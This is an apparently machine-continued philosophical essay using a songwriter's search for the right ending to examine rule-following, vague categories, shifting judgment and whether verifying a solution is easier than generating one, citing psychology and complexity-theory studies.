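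They add that people judge an act right or wrong because of what it is like in other respects. Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describes someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she goes back to her first verdict. If there were no pattern in the facts, it would be hard to explain why people revise their verdicts in response to them.

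Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. The songwriter has about 430 million possible endings, so a complete taste in endings is a list of 430 million yes-or-no verdicts. At one binary digit per verdict, the list would take up about 54 megabytes. Most such lists follow no pattern. In any code of zeros and ones, fewer than one list in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the list itself. A brain might well have room for 54 megabytes, but nobody could learn a taste with no pattern from a hundred examples, because those verdicts would be no guide to the next one.

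So if the songwriter's bandmate has watched her judge a hundred endings and can predict what she will think of the next one, her verdicts must follow a pattern that can be described much more briefly than by listing them. She has rejected every ending this week, so guessing "no" correctly wouldn't show that he has learned the pattern. He could instead try to predict which of two rejected endings she will dislike less. If he is right more often than chance, he has learned something from her examples, even if neither of them can say what it is.

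### Jade and a dancing son

Tsu has four replies to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. One, from the philosopher Jay Garfield, is that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case somebody would have stated it by now. Nobody has done so for "game". But people do learn patterns that they can't state. English speakers say "a big red house" and find "a red big house" wrong, though few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) mentions a similar comparison, that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar is a matter of rules.

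Two more of Tsu's replies appeal to rival accounts of what people learn. Perhaps they learn what typical members of a category are like, which would explain why they take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. Or perhaps they learn rules with exceptions. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they take it back when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu thinks either account could explain how people cope with new cases even if no pattern is common to all of them.

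These replies work only if a pattern has to be a feature that every member shares, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith meant something looser. The members of a category could all be similar enough to the typical cases, or they could all fit a rule with a finite list of exceptions. If people learn categories in either of these ways, that supports the claim that there is a pattern to learn.

Tsu's fourth and most interesting reply comes from John McDowell. People may sort things consistently because of what they themselves have in common, even if the things have little in common independently of those people. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colorful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they had in common, and still have no idea why anyone would call the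 dance piety. To apply the word to new cases, he would have to come to see things as the locals do. McDowell, borrowing from Stanley Cavell, describes this as sharing "routes of interest and feeling" and a sense of what is similar to what.

Tsu makes a related point about jade. People consistently apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, although they differ in chemistry and a chemist sorting by structure would separate them. One could say that both have the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers such a pattern too trivial to be worth denying.

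He is right that it would be trivial to "describe" the songwriter's taste by listing every ending she would accept. But a list that needs a new entry for every new case can't be learned, at least from examples. The learner needs something between a single common nature and a complete list. Jade is well within that range, because its list has only two entries and is easy to learn.

McDowell's reply is compatible with the arithmetic, because whether a list has a short description depends partly on the language of the description. The songwriter's taste might have a short description in terms of what sounds forced, tender or resigned to people who grew up on the same records. The same description in pitches and intervals might be impractically long, because it would have to include an account of those listeners. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is a pattern, but no one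 could find it by studying only the notes, as McDowell says.

### Saying that no one can state the rule

McDowell claimed only that there may be no rule, though he is often read as claiming that there is none. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a 1981 passage in which McDowell says that however many examples of an evaluative term we list and describe in other terms, there *may* be no way in those terms of "grouping just such items together". As Tsu notes, this means only that a pattern need not exist. McDowell also wrote that a good person knows what to do on each occasion "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". That is a claim about how she knows, and it could be true whether or not her verdicts fit a principle.

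At least four different claims are in play in this debate, and they are easy to confuse:

- Nobody has stated the rule.
- The rule is too complicated for anyone to state.
- No one can state the rule without using the very word it is supposed to explain, or others like it.
- There is no rule.

None of the first three implies the last. Väyrynen points out that a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a pattern. He also separates what a word means from what it applies to. Perhaps nobody could work out a rule for "right" just by understanding the word, but someone could still discover one by investigating right acts. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists found out what all water has in common. Similarly, a musicologist might one day discover what the songwriter's favorite endings share, even if the songwriter doesn't know.

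A rule can let the same feature count for something in one case and against it in another. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it at dinner and a reason not to make it at a funeral. Particularists have often argued from such cases that there are no moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard reply that a principle can mention the circumstances as well as the feature. For example, on one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor only if the act is consistent with the moral law. The songwriter likes an ending on the home note after some phrases and hates it after others, but these reactions could easily follow a rule about both the note and the phrase.

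Väyrynen doubts that anyone has produced a positive argument for the view that evaluative words have no pattern, but he mainly argues that it would not matter much if they had none, because many non-evaluative words also resist explanation in other terms. For all anyone knows, the things that count as pain may have no physical similarity to one another, and may share only the role that pain plays in a creature's life. Few people would conclude that "pain" is an empty word. If this is a general feature of language, the songwriter's failure to explain "right" in terms of notes and chords is not evidence for or against her, since meaningful and empty words would both resist such an explanation.

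Some philosophers argue for more than the mere possibility of a rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person could judge new moral cases reliably only if the number of considerations that count as reasons were finite and other factors strengthened or canceled them in regular ways. Their critics answer that a wise person may judge well in a wide range of cases but fail in an utterly novel one. If so, the pattern in her verdicts may extend no further than her competence, and beyond that there may be no verdict for a rule to match.

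### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

The pattern argument leaves open the harder question of what determines which pattern the person was following, since any set of past verdicts fits many patterns.

Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using addition as his example. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57. She answers 125. A skeptic suggests that she has misunderstood her own past use of "plus" and always meant *quus* by it. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. If so, she should answer 5 to be faithful to what she meant. This is absurd, but every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The skeptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition rather than quus.

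The songwriter's case is the same. An ending is *schmight* if she hears it before Saturday and it is right, or if she hears it on Saturday or later and it finishes on the lowest note she can sing. Every verdict she has given this week fits "schmight" as well as it fits "right". On Saturday the skeptic tells her that she has been looking for schmight endings all along, so she should now accept any ending that finishes on her lowest note.

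She will naturally say that she would never have accepted the growl. She is then appealing to her dispositions, meaning what she would do in various circumstances, and not only to what she has done. This rules out "schmight", but Kripke gave two reasons for thinking dispositions can't be the whole answer.

One problem with dispositions is that they are finite. Addition covers numbers so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give the right answer for those. The songwriter has a similar problem, even with only 430 million endings to consider. After the first few thousand, she would hardly be able to hear the difference between them, and what she was disposed to say would depend little on the song.

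People are also disposed to make mistakes. Some regularly forget to carry when they add. If a person's dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", someone who did this would be correctly performing some other operation rather than adding badly. Similarly, an account of what the songwriter would do includes the endings she would reject because the piano has a flat string, and nothing in the account marks those rejections as mistakes. A list of good conditions would exclude some of these mistakes but, as before, not all.

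Kripke thought that the skeptic can't be answered by saying that addition is simpler than quus, or that "right" is simpler than "schmight". Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant only if there is already a fact about what the person meant, and the skeptic was asking what that fact could be.

### Why a definition would not help

A definition would not solve the songwriter's problem, because the skeptic can question the words used in it. The woman who answers 125 can define addition by saying that adding 57 to 68 means starting at 68 and counting on 57 places. The skeptic will then ask what she has always meant by "counting", and he can invent a deviant version of counting too. He can do the same with the word "under" in the marathon runner's criterion.

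Kripke's problem is therefore no reason to think that a goal with a criterion has content and a goal without one has none. If the skeptic is right, nobody's words mean anything in particular, whether they are an accountant's or a songwriter's. If he is wrong, something other than a stated rule gives words their content, and it may do so for the songwriter's words too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that followers of Kant need not worry about Wittgenstein's remarks on rules if those remarks count against Kant's moral law only in the way that they count against the basic rules of logic.

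However, some answers to Kripke explain what accountants mean much better than what songwriters mean. On his reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that she means addition. Other people count her as meaning addition because her answers generally agree with theirs, and they correct her when she forgets to carry. Accountants almost always agree with one another about sums. People disagree a great deal about justice, but they agree on many clear injustices and argue about the rest in terms that each side understands, so shared use gives "just" at least some of the support it gives addition.

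Hardly anyone but the songwriter has a view about the last eight notes of her song. If agreement with others separates a correct verdict from one that merely seems correct, she has to rely on her bandmate and on whatever sense of a good ending they both got from the same records. If she can be her own standard, each of her verdicts has to be checked against her other verdicts, as the accountant's are checked against other people's.

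The pattern argument can't supply this on its own, because mistakes can have patterns too. If she rejected every ending she heard while hungry, her bandmate could learn to predict it, but he would only have learned how hunger affects her verdicts. He would have better evidence of a standard if she took those rejections back after eating, and if the verdicts she kept stayed the same from week to week. But if she accepts eight notes on Monday and rejects the same eight on Thursday, and neither of them can find anything that changed, it is hard to see which verdict could be the mistake.

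## Do people's judgments stay the same from one occasion to the next?

People's judgments often change, even about whether something is furniture. For *Natural categories*, thirty Princeton students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then judged them all again about a month later. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They were more likely to disagree with each other, and to change their answers, about borderline items like bookends.

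*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, over the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. A later study by other psychologists found 19% and 10%. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers changed for borderline items.

Even 22% is far from random. If someone says yes to an item with probability p each time, the chance that her two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). For a coin toss this is 50%. For it to be 22%, she would have to give her preferred answer about 87% of the time. So when a group splits evenly over bookends, much of the disagreement is probably between people who each have a fairly steady opinion. In the same way, the songwriter could be consistent by her own standard even if her bandmate had a different one.

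She would still change some of her verdicts, though. If she accepts eight notes on Monday and rejects them on Thursday, there are at least three ways to understand it:

- **Error:** her goal stayed the same, and she misjudged the notes on one of the two days.
- **Vagueness:** her goal clearly includes some endings and clearly excludes others, but it leaves these notes undecided, so neither verdict was a mistake.
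- **Making:** her judgments partly create her goal, and by Thursday, after judging dozens more endings, she was looking for something slightly different.

Pluto's reclassification is a simple example of making. Astronomers stopped calling it a planet in 2006 because they had adopted a new criterion, not because they concluded that earlier astronomers had misjudged it. But the astronomers knew they were changing the criterion, and the songwriter might not know.

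### Not knowing, or nothing to know

People who waver about whether an olive is a fruit may be unsure of a fact, or there may be no fact to know. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people answer more consistently over time when they are allowed to say "don't know". The option made answers to factual questions more consistent, presumably because people can often tell when they are guessing, but it did not do so for questions about concepts.

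This is evidence that vagueness, rather than error, explains why people's judgments about everyday categories change. If people changed their minds about olives because they were missing some fact about fruit, we would expect them to notice sometimes and choose "don't know". But people would choose that option only if they suspected they might be wrong, and the songwriter who rejected the right notes because of a flat string felt quite sure of herself.

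In an earlier paper, *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) went back to the Princeton answers and found that 324 of 482 items had received a yes between 5% and 95% of the time. The original list included many doubtful items, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all the things people classify are borderline. Hampton could also predict how often people would say yes to an item from how typical other people thought it was, with a correlation of 0.85 even among those 324 items.

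These answers come from a group, so they don't prove that each person's judgments vary in an orderly way. But if the songwriter's do, she would learn more from how often she accepts an ending than from a single yes or no. An ending she accepts nine times out of ten may be closer to what she wants than one she accepts four times out of ten, even though she has accepted and rejected each at least once.

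### Stricter, or looking for something else?

Verheyen and her or his colleagues' question was what changes when people change their answers.

Sixty first-year psychology students in Leuven, Belgium, judged whether 132 items, most of them borderline, belonged to one of six categories, and repeated the task a month later. They changed 16% of their answers about fish, sports and tools, and 19% of their answers about goal-based categories such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items got the same answer both times from every student, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as trout, tennis and hammers.

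A person who changes her answers may have become stricter or more lenient, or she may have started using a different criterion. Suppose she counts an activity as a sport if it takes physical effort. If she becomes stricter, she might drop hiking from her list, but she wouldn't add anything. If she starts to care about competition instead, she might drop hiking and add chess.

Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these two kinds of change. It sorts people into groups by which items they tend to accept, and estimates how demanding each person is. 73% of students switched groups for at least one of the six categories. Across all students and categories, there were 67 switches out of a possible 360. The experimenters had chosen categories already known to divide people into two groups, so switching is probably less common in other categories.

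Many people therefore seem to have more than one standard for the same word. Tennis is a sport by either standard, so judgments about some cases can stay the same. Other cases may qualify by one standard but not the other, so a single vague boundary doesn't fully describe how people use the word. With goals, people may want several things that compete. The same student might judge ways of getting from Brussels to London by comfort one day and by speed another.

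The songwriter could check her own verdicts for this. If on Thursday she accepts only some of the endings she accepted on Monday, and no new ones, she has probably become pickier. If she has dropped the tender endings and added surprising ones, she may have two goals that she calls by the same name. An ending that is both tender and surprising would then be a safer choice than one that fits Monday's goal perfectly but not Thursday's.

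### What averages hide

The high correlations that Rosch and Mervis found between shared features and typicality came from average ratings. In 1987 Barsalou pointed out that individuals agree with each other much less. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that when Barsalou compared the typicality ratings of every possible pair of people, the mean correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across twenty groups. Each person's ratings also changed between occasions. According to *Barsalou* (2012), an Academic Logbook blog summary of his chapter, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings was about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more.

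Averages can look very stable even when individuals don't. If the typical correlation between two people is r, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is:

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r at 0.45 and thirty people in each group, R is 0.96.

Barsalou concluded that people put a concept together when they need it, and he called the idea of stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction". This would fit the view that judging helps to make a goal. Scott thinks the evidence is too weak to support this. Most of the disagreement between a person's own ratings involved moderately typical items, and ratings have more room to vary in the middle of a seven-point scale than at the ends. When Barsalou later had people rank items instead of rating them, their answers varied less.

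Some of the variation also arises because people aren't told what situation to consider. *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018) describes an experiment in which ratings correlated at 0.45 between people and at 0.81 within a person after two weeks. When the experimenters specified a context, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.88. People who rate coffee as a more typical drink after reading about two secretaries on their midmorning break may be answering a narrower question, as Scott says. Their concept of a drink has not necessarily changed. The songwriter might likewise be more consistent if she decided whether she was judging an ending for a small club or for a lullaby album.

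She could also average her own verdicts. If her ratings on any two days correlate at 0.80, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between her averages over two separate sets of ten days. Averaging helps only if her verdicts vary around one standard, though. If she alternates between wanting tenderness and wanting surprise, the ending with the best average may be a compromise that she doesn't love on any day.

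### When blue dots become rare

What people have just seen can also shift their standards in a consistent direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The others, who saw the same mix throughout, judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200.

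The first experiment analyzed data from only 21 students, but the effect still appeared when the experimenters told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed, and people called fewer dots blue. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more of the other faces as threats, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

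This could keep the songwriter working on her ending for a long time. As she improves, she will write fewer obviously bad endings, and she may begin to hear faults in endings she would have accepted earlier in the week. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce social problems can fail to notice their own success for the same reason. Someone who wants a just society might therefore not recognize one if it came about.

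A shift in someone's standard may or may not be a mistake, depending on whether the standard is supposed to be relative to what is available. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds fewer yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but that a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The people who were paid to be consistent were supposed to keep a fixed standard and did not, so they seem to have made an error, even if nothing in nature settles exactly where blue begins. If a person has never decided whether her standard should be relative, there may be no answer to whether she made a mistake.

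Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most studies of visual search, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare, and they miss a larger share of the targets. So the songwriter can't assume she knows which way her standards have moved. She could find out by recording some of Monday's endings and mixing them with Thursday's.

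### Giving reasons

The songwriter's bandmate keeps asking her what is wrong with his suggestions, and being asked may affect her verdicts. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't list reasons.

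Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. A student might mention that a jam is lumpy because lumpiness is easy to describe, and then mark the jam down for it. But disagreeing with experts about jam isn't clearly an error, since students may want a jam they enjoy rather than one experts admire.

In a 1993 study by Wilson, Schooler and others, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first explained their preferences were less happy with their choice a few weeks later than those who had not. This is a better test, and the result looks more like error, because it rests on the students' own later reactions.

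The jam result comes from only 49 tasters, so it needs stronger support. Psychologists have tested a related effect on a much larger scale. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were worse at picking him out of a lineup. More than thirty laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. Describing the face reduced correct identifications by about 4 percentage points when people did it right after the video, and by about 16 points when they did it twenty minutes later, just before the lineup.

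A lineup has a fixed right answer, so these people were making mistakes. Describing a face can evidently interfere with recognizing it, but how much depends on the timing. This is a reason for the songwriter to listen first and explain afterward. It doesn't show that her unexplained verdicts are right, since they have no fixed answer to be checked against.

### Criteria that arrive late

People sometimes judge cases to find out what their criteria are. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), the computer scientist Shreya Shankar and her colleagues studied nine people who build software with language models, which are programs that generate text. The participants graded a model's outputs as good or bad and wrote criteria so that a computer could grade the rest. They revised the criteria as they went, which Shankar and her colleagues called *criteria drift*. The researchers observed that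 people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

Of these findings, this one is the closest to the songwriter's week at the piano. The graders may have made new criteria as they worked, or they may have discovered criteria they already had. Fiona, who went out to catch a fish, might add "not poisoned" to her criteria only after she catches the minnow, though she never wanted a poisoned fish. A grader who adds a rule after seeing a bad output may likewise be stating something she wanted all along. The study is an early observation that criteria change during grading. It had nine participants and no second group that saw different outputs, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the graders would have ended up with the same criteria whatever they had seen.

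### The same endings in a different order

A larger experiment could separate the three possibilities by varying the order in which people judge things. Suppose two hundred songwriters get the same unfinished song and the same sixty endings. Half hear the abrupt endings first, and half start with the slow, falling ones. A month later, when they are rested and the piano is in tune, they all judge twenty new endings twice.

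If the order only caused temporary errors, the two groups should now give similar verdicts. If the songwriters' goals were vague about borderline cases, they should agree on the clear cases and waver on the rest, with no lasting difference between the groups. If judging helped form their goals, the groups should still differ, and each songwriter should judge fairly consistently.

A lasting difference between the groups could still be an error. For example, people who hear thirty abrupt endings in a row may stop noticing what is good about slow ones. To check, the experimenters could play each group the endings in the order the other group heard, then ask which of their earlier verdicts they would now take back. If both groups took back the same ones, that would suggest that one order had misled them. If each group stood by its own verdicts and didn't think the other group was mistaken, the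 better explanation would be that judging the endings had changed their goals. Even this would not be conclusive, because people would be judging the endings again, which could change their goals a second time.

The experiments on categories asked people the same questions twice but didn't vary what they judged in between. Levari and colleagues did vary it, but only within a single session, so the shift they found could be temporary or permanent. For everyday categories, people's judgments of clear cases stayed stable, and letting them answer "don't know" didn't make their answers more consistent. Both results favor vagueness around a stable core. The songwriter's goal may be different, because she has no clear case of a right ending to act as a core. If the two groups in the experiment continued to judge differently, her goal probably allowed either kind of ending when she sat down at the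 piano, and what she happened to play first helped decide between them.

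## Is recognizing a good outcome easier than producing one?

Even if the songwriter's standards never changed, she would still have to write an ending that met them. *Generation* means producing a candidate that meets a condition, and *verification* means checking whether a given candidate meets it. She is relying on verification being easier than generation. If it is, she can make up for not knowing how to write the right ending by trying many.

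Whether she is right depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

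### Fifty numbers

Do any of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 46 and 58 add up to 100? It may take a minute to find 23, 31 and 46, but only a few seconds to check them. This is an example of the *subset sum* problem, which gets much harder as the list grows. Each number is either in the subset or out of it, so a list of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tried a billion subsets per second would take 13 days to try them all, but checking one subset takes at most 49 additions. With 100 numbers, the search would take about 40 trillion years, and checking a subset would take at most 99 additions.

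One faster method than trying everything is to split the 50 numbers into two groups of 25, list the 34 million or so possible sums for each group, and look for a pair of sums, one from each group, that adds up to the target. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. But the work doubles with every two numbers added to the list, so this method also becomes impractical for a long enough list.

Computer scientists put a problem in the class *P* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check within such a time. For subset sum, the evidence is the subset itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the *P versus NP* question is whether the reverse is true. Nobody has proved it either way, but most computer scientists believe that some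 problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, subset sum is one of these problems, because a fast method for solving it would lead to fast methods for everything in NP.

Internet security depends on some answers being much easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

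### If everyone were Mozart

In *Reasons to believe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2006) offered ten arguments that P and NP are different. His philosophical argument is that if they were the same, there would be no fundamental gap between solving a problem and recognizing its solution. "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart," he wrote, and everyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss. He added that if we lived in such a world, evolution should already have taken advantage of it.

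If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find out whether anything met a condition that it could quickly check. If it could quickly check whether a symphony was good, a listener could use it to compose like Mozart without any musical ideas of her own. She could ask whether any good symphony of a certain length starts with a C. If the answer was yes, she could ask whether any starts with a C and then an E, and continue like this to the last note.

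But this works only if appreciation is a test that a computer can run, one that quickly gives any musical score a yes or no regardless of who is listening or when. A reader asked Aaronson whether solving such problems was really as rich as creativity in general. He agreed that Mozart was "a tougher sell", but said that solving them was as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, which includes proving theorems and finding short theories that explain observations.

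The songwriter's judgment isn't yet a test of this kind, because it varies from day to day and with the state of the piano. A program that predicted her verdicts perfectly would fix part of the problem, since it could find an ending she would accept on Thursday after a good night's sleep. But that ending might seem right to her without being right.

### A program that stops

John Wentworth, who works on how to get AI systems to do what people want, has pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P and NP are different, that would show only that some of these problems have solutions that are harder to find than to check, not how often checking is easy in general.

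His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts. If such a method existed, we could write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite of what the method predicts. The program would run forever if the method predicted that it would halt, and halt if the method predicted that it would run forever. The method would be wrong about this program, so it can't work for every program.

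A reader replied that most people believe checking is easier than producing because of ordinary experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and finding out whether software is useful is easier than programming it. People can also refuse candidates that are hard to judge. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of precisely measuring one that comes to 6.000001 inches. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can insist on one that obviously does.

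This reply is good, but it has limits. As another comment noted, reviewing papers is easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Refusing doubtful cases also works only if there are clear ones. The songwriter loses nothing by throwing away every ending she is unsure about, as long as some right endings sound right immediately. But the only right ending might sound odd the first time she hears it.

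How hard something is to check can also depend on what information comes with it. Reversing Cook's example shows this. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of exactly two large primes, by picking the primes and multiplying them. But there is no known quick way to check from the number alone that it is such a product. If the person who made it also provides the primes, checking is easy. The songwriter can't get this kind of help with her endings, because no one can give her a proof that eight notes are right.

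Finding can be harder than checking even when neither is possible in general. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare discovering true statements about what a program does with checking proposed ones. They prove that both tasks face limits like the undecidability of the halting problem, and they give a precise sense in which discovery is harder.

### Nothing wrong and nothing better

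A person can prove that some of the numbers on a list add up to 100 by showing which ones do. If none do, she may have to rule out every subset to prove it. Nobody knows whether every "no" answer to this kind of problem, called a subset sum problem, has evidence that is quick to check.

Many claims that something is good are of this second kind. A program is secure only if nothing an attacker might type will break it, and a route through twenty cities is the shortest only if no other route is shorter. Anyone can add up the length of one route, but the total doesn't show whether another is shorter.

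A just society may be the hardest example to recognize. A visitor who saw a court take a bribe would know that something was wrong, but one who saw no injustice in a year could still have missed some. And if a just society is one that no achievable change would make fairer, she would also have to know about societies that don't exist. One flaw is enough to rule something out, which is partly why people are often surer of what they don't want.

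The songwriter could mean several things by "right". If she only wants an ending that moves her, she may be able to tell by listening to it. If she wants one with nothing wrong with it, she also has to consider faults she might not notice, such as an accidental resemblance to someone else's song. If she wants one at least as good as any other, listening to it can't be enough, because the answer also depends on the other 430 million endings.

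### Choosing a refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that he and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disagree about how easy it is to verify solutions. He thinks Christiano considers it generally easy, and so expects people to be able to delegate difficult research to AI systems. Wentworth thinks people are bad at checking even the things in their own homes. He looked at his keyboard, carpet, chair and refrigerator, and believes that most of them have flaws that make his life worse. Those flaws would have been worth paying to fix, but he didn't know to look for them when he bought the items. For example, a desk might put his neck at a slightly awkward angle, and he would adjust without thinking and later wonder why he was sore.

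Several readers objected that Wentworth had argued that checking isn't easy, when the usual claim is only that it's easier than producing. People can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and a buyer who overlooks a flaw in a chair would probably build a worse chair. Some readers also said that the post misrepresented Christiano, who didn't respond there. Wentworth granted that some properties of a chair are easy to check, but argued that these usually don't include everything that matters to us.

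Both sides can be right about chairs. But the songwriter needs to know more than whether recognizing a good ending is easier than writing one. If she accepts the wrong ending, it doesn't help her that writing the right one would have been even harder. She needs to know whether what she can hear at the piano is what she cares about. If she wants a song that people will still love in twenty years, she won't be able to hear much of what matters when she plays it this week.

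In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that most real problems aren't in NP. He gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He couldn't write down a test that the best refrigerator would pass, and if someone gave him a proof that a particular model was best, he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about his values. Another reader replied that this has little to do with how much computing the choice requires. A problem in complexity theory includes an exact statement of what counts as a solution. Nobody has written one for the refrigerator, so it doesn't yet make sense to ask whether choosing one is in NP. If Wentworth had a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, he could easily score every model in the store and buy the best one.

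The songwriter is in the same position. If she could write down her test, a computer that ran it a million times a second could try all 430 million endings in about seven minutes. She is stuck because she has no version of the test that anyone else can run, and complexity theory can't help her write one. It compares the computation needed to find a solution with the computation needed to check one, which assumes that what counts as a solution is already defined. So even a proof that P and NP are different would give us no reason to think that her goal has content.

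### Warmer and colder

Suppose that something does settle which endings are right, and that the songwriter recognizes them perfectly. She would then know when to stop searching, but she wouldn't find a right ending any sooner. At five seconds per ending, it would take her 68 years to hear all of them. If only one is right and she tries them in random order, she should expect to search for about 34 years.

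Suppose that a voice also tells her which notes are right after every attempt. She can try up to twelve pitches for the first note, then up to twelve for the second, and so on, so she needs at most 8 × 12 = 96 tries, which take eight minutes. (If she played the same pitch for all eight notes, then moved to the next pitch, she would need at most twelve tries.) The right ending is the same in both cases, and she recognizes it equally well, but she can now learn from a wrong ending where to look next.

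Programmers have the same difficulty with AI agents, which are programs that choose actions. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that starts in the top left corner of a maze and has examples of success only from the bottom right. If it learns to separate those successes sharply from everything else, it may give every place along the way a score close to zero. Those places aren't successes, but the agent can't use such similar scores to tell which way to go. The paper's solution is to compare how well each place would fit the evidence if it were labeled a success and if it were labeled a failure. An unfamiliar place fits either label fairly well, so it gets a middling score, which gives the agent a reason to explore it.

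The songwriter's sense that some rejected endings come closer than others could help in the same way. As discussed earlier, that sense is some evidence that she is looking for something in particular. It may also be the only thing that makes her search practical, because she tries only a few dozen endings a week.

But an ending that sounds better may not be closer to the right one. Each of the eight notes has eleven alternatives, so she can change any ending in 88 ways by replacing one note. She could try them all, keep the best, and repeat until no change improves the ending. This might leave her with a pleasant ending that any single change makes worse, even though the right one differs from it in five notes. The voice in the example was so helpful because it judged each note separately, but in a real melody, whether a note works depends on the notes around it.

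### Ninety-nine wrong endings

The songwriter's recognition isn't perfect, either. Suppose one ending in a million is right, so there are about 430 right endings. Suppose also that she accepts every right ending and only one in 10,000 wrong ones, which would take an extremely good ear. If she heard all the endings, she would still accept about 43,000 wrong ones.

If she tries endings at random, each has a 0.000001 chance of being right and accepted and about a 0.0001 chance of being wrong and accepted, for a total of about 0.000101. On average, she will accept one after about 9,900 tries, or just under 14 hours of listening. But only one in every 101 endings she accepts is right, so she will almost certainly stop at a wrong one and feel that she has found what she was looking for.

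Listening twice helps if her mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated. Only one wrong ending in 100 million would fool her both times, so about 99% of the endings she accepted twice would be right. She would need about 57 days of first hearings to find a right one. But her mistakes are probably related. If an ending fools her because she half remembers it from a commercial, it is likely to fool her again the next day.

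She could also improve her odds by writing better endings. Suppose she has the same ear, but she is an experienced songwriter who doesn't choose notes at random, and one in every 100 endings she writes is right. Then about 99% of the endings she accepts are right, whereas almost all the random ones she accepted were wrong. So people can't say how far to trust someone's recognition without knowing where the candidates come from, and the ability to produce good candidates makes an acceptance more trustworthy.

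*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) derives a similar result for candidates that vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. If a checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the top-scoring candidate out of 4,096 gives about half the improvement a perfect checker would. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect checker could do as well with fewer than 20 candidates.

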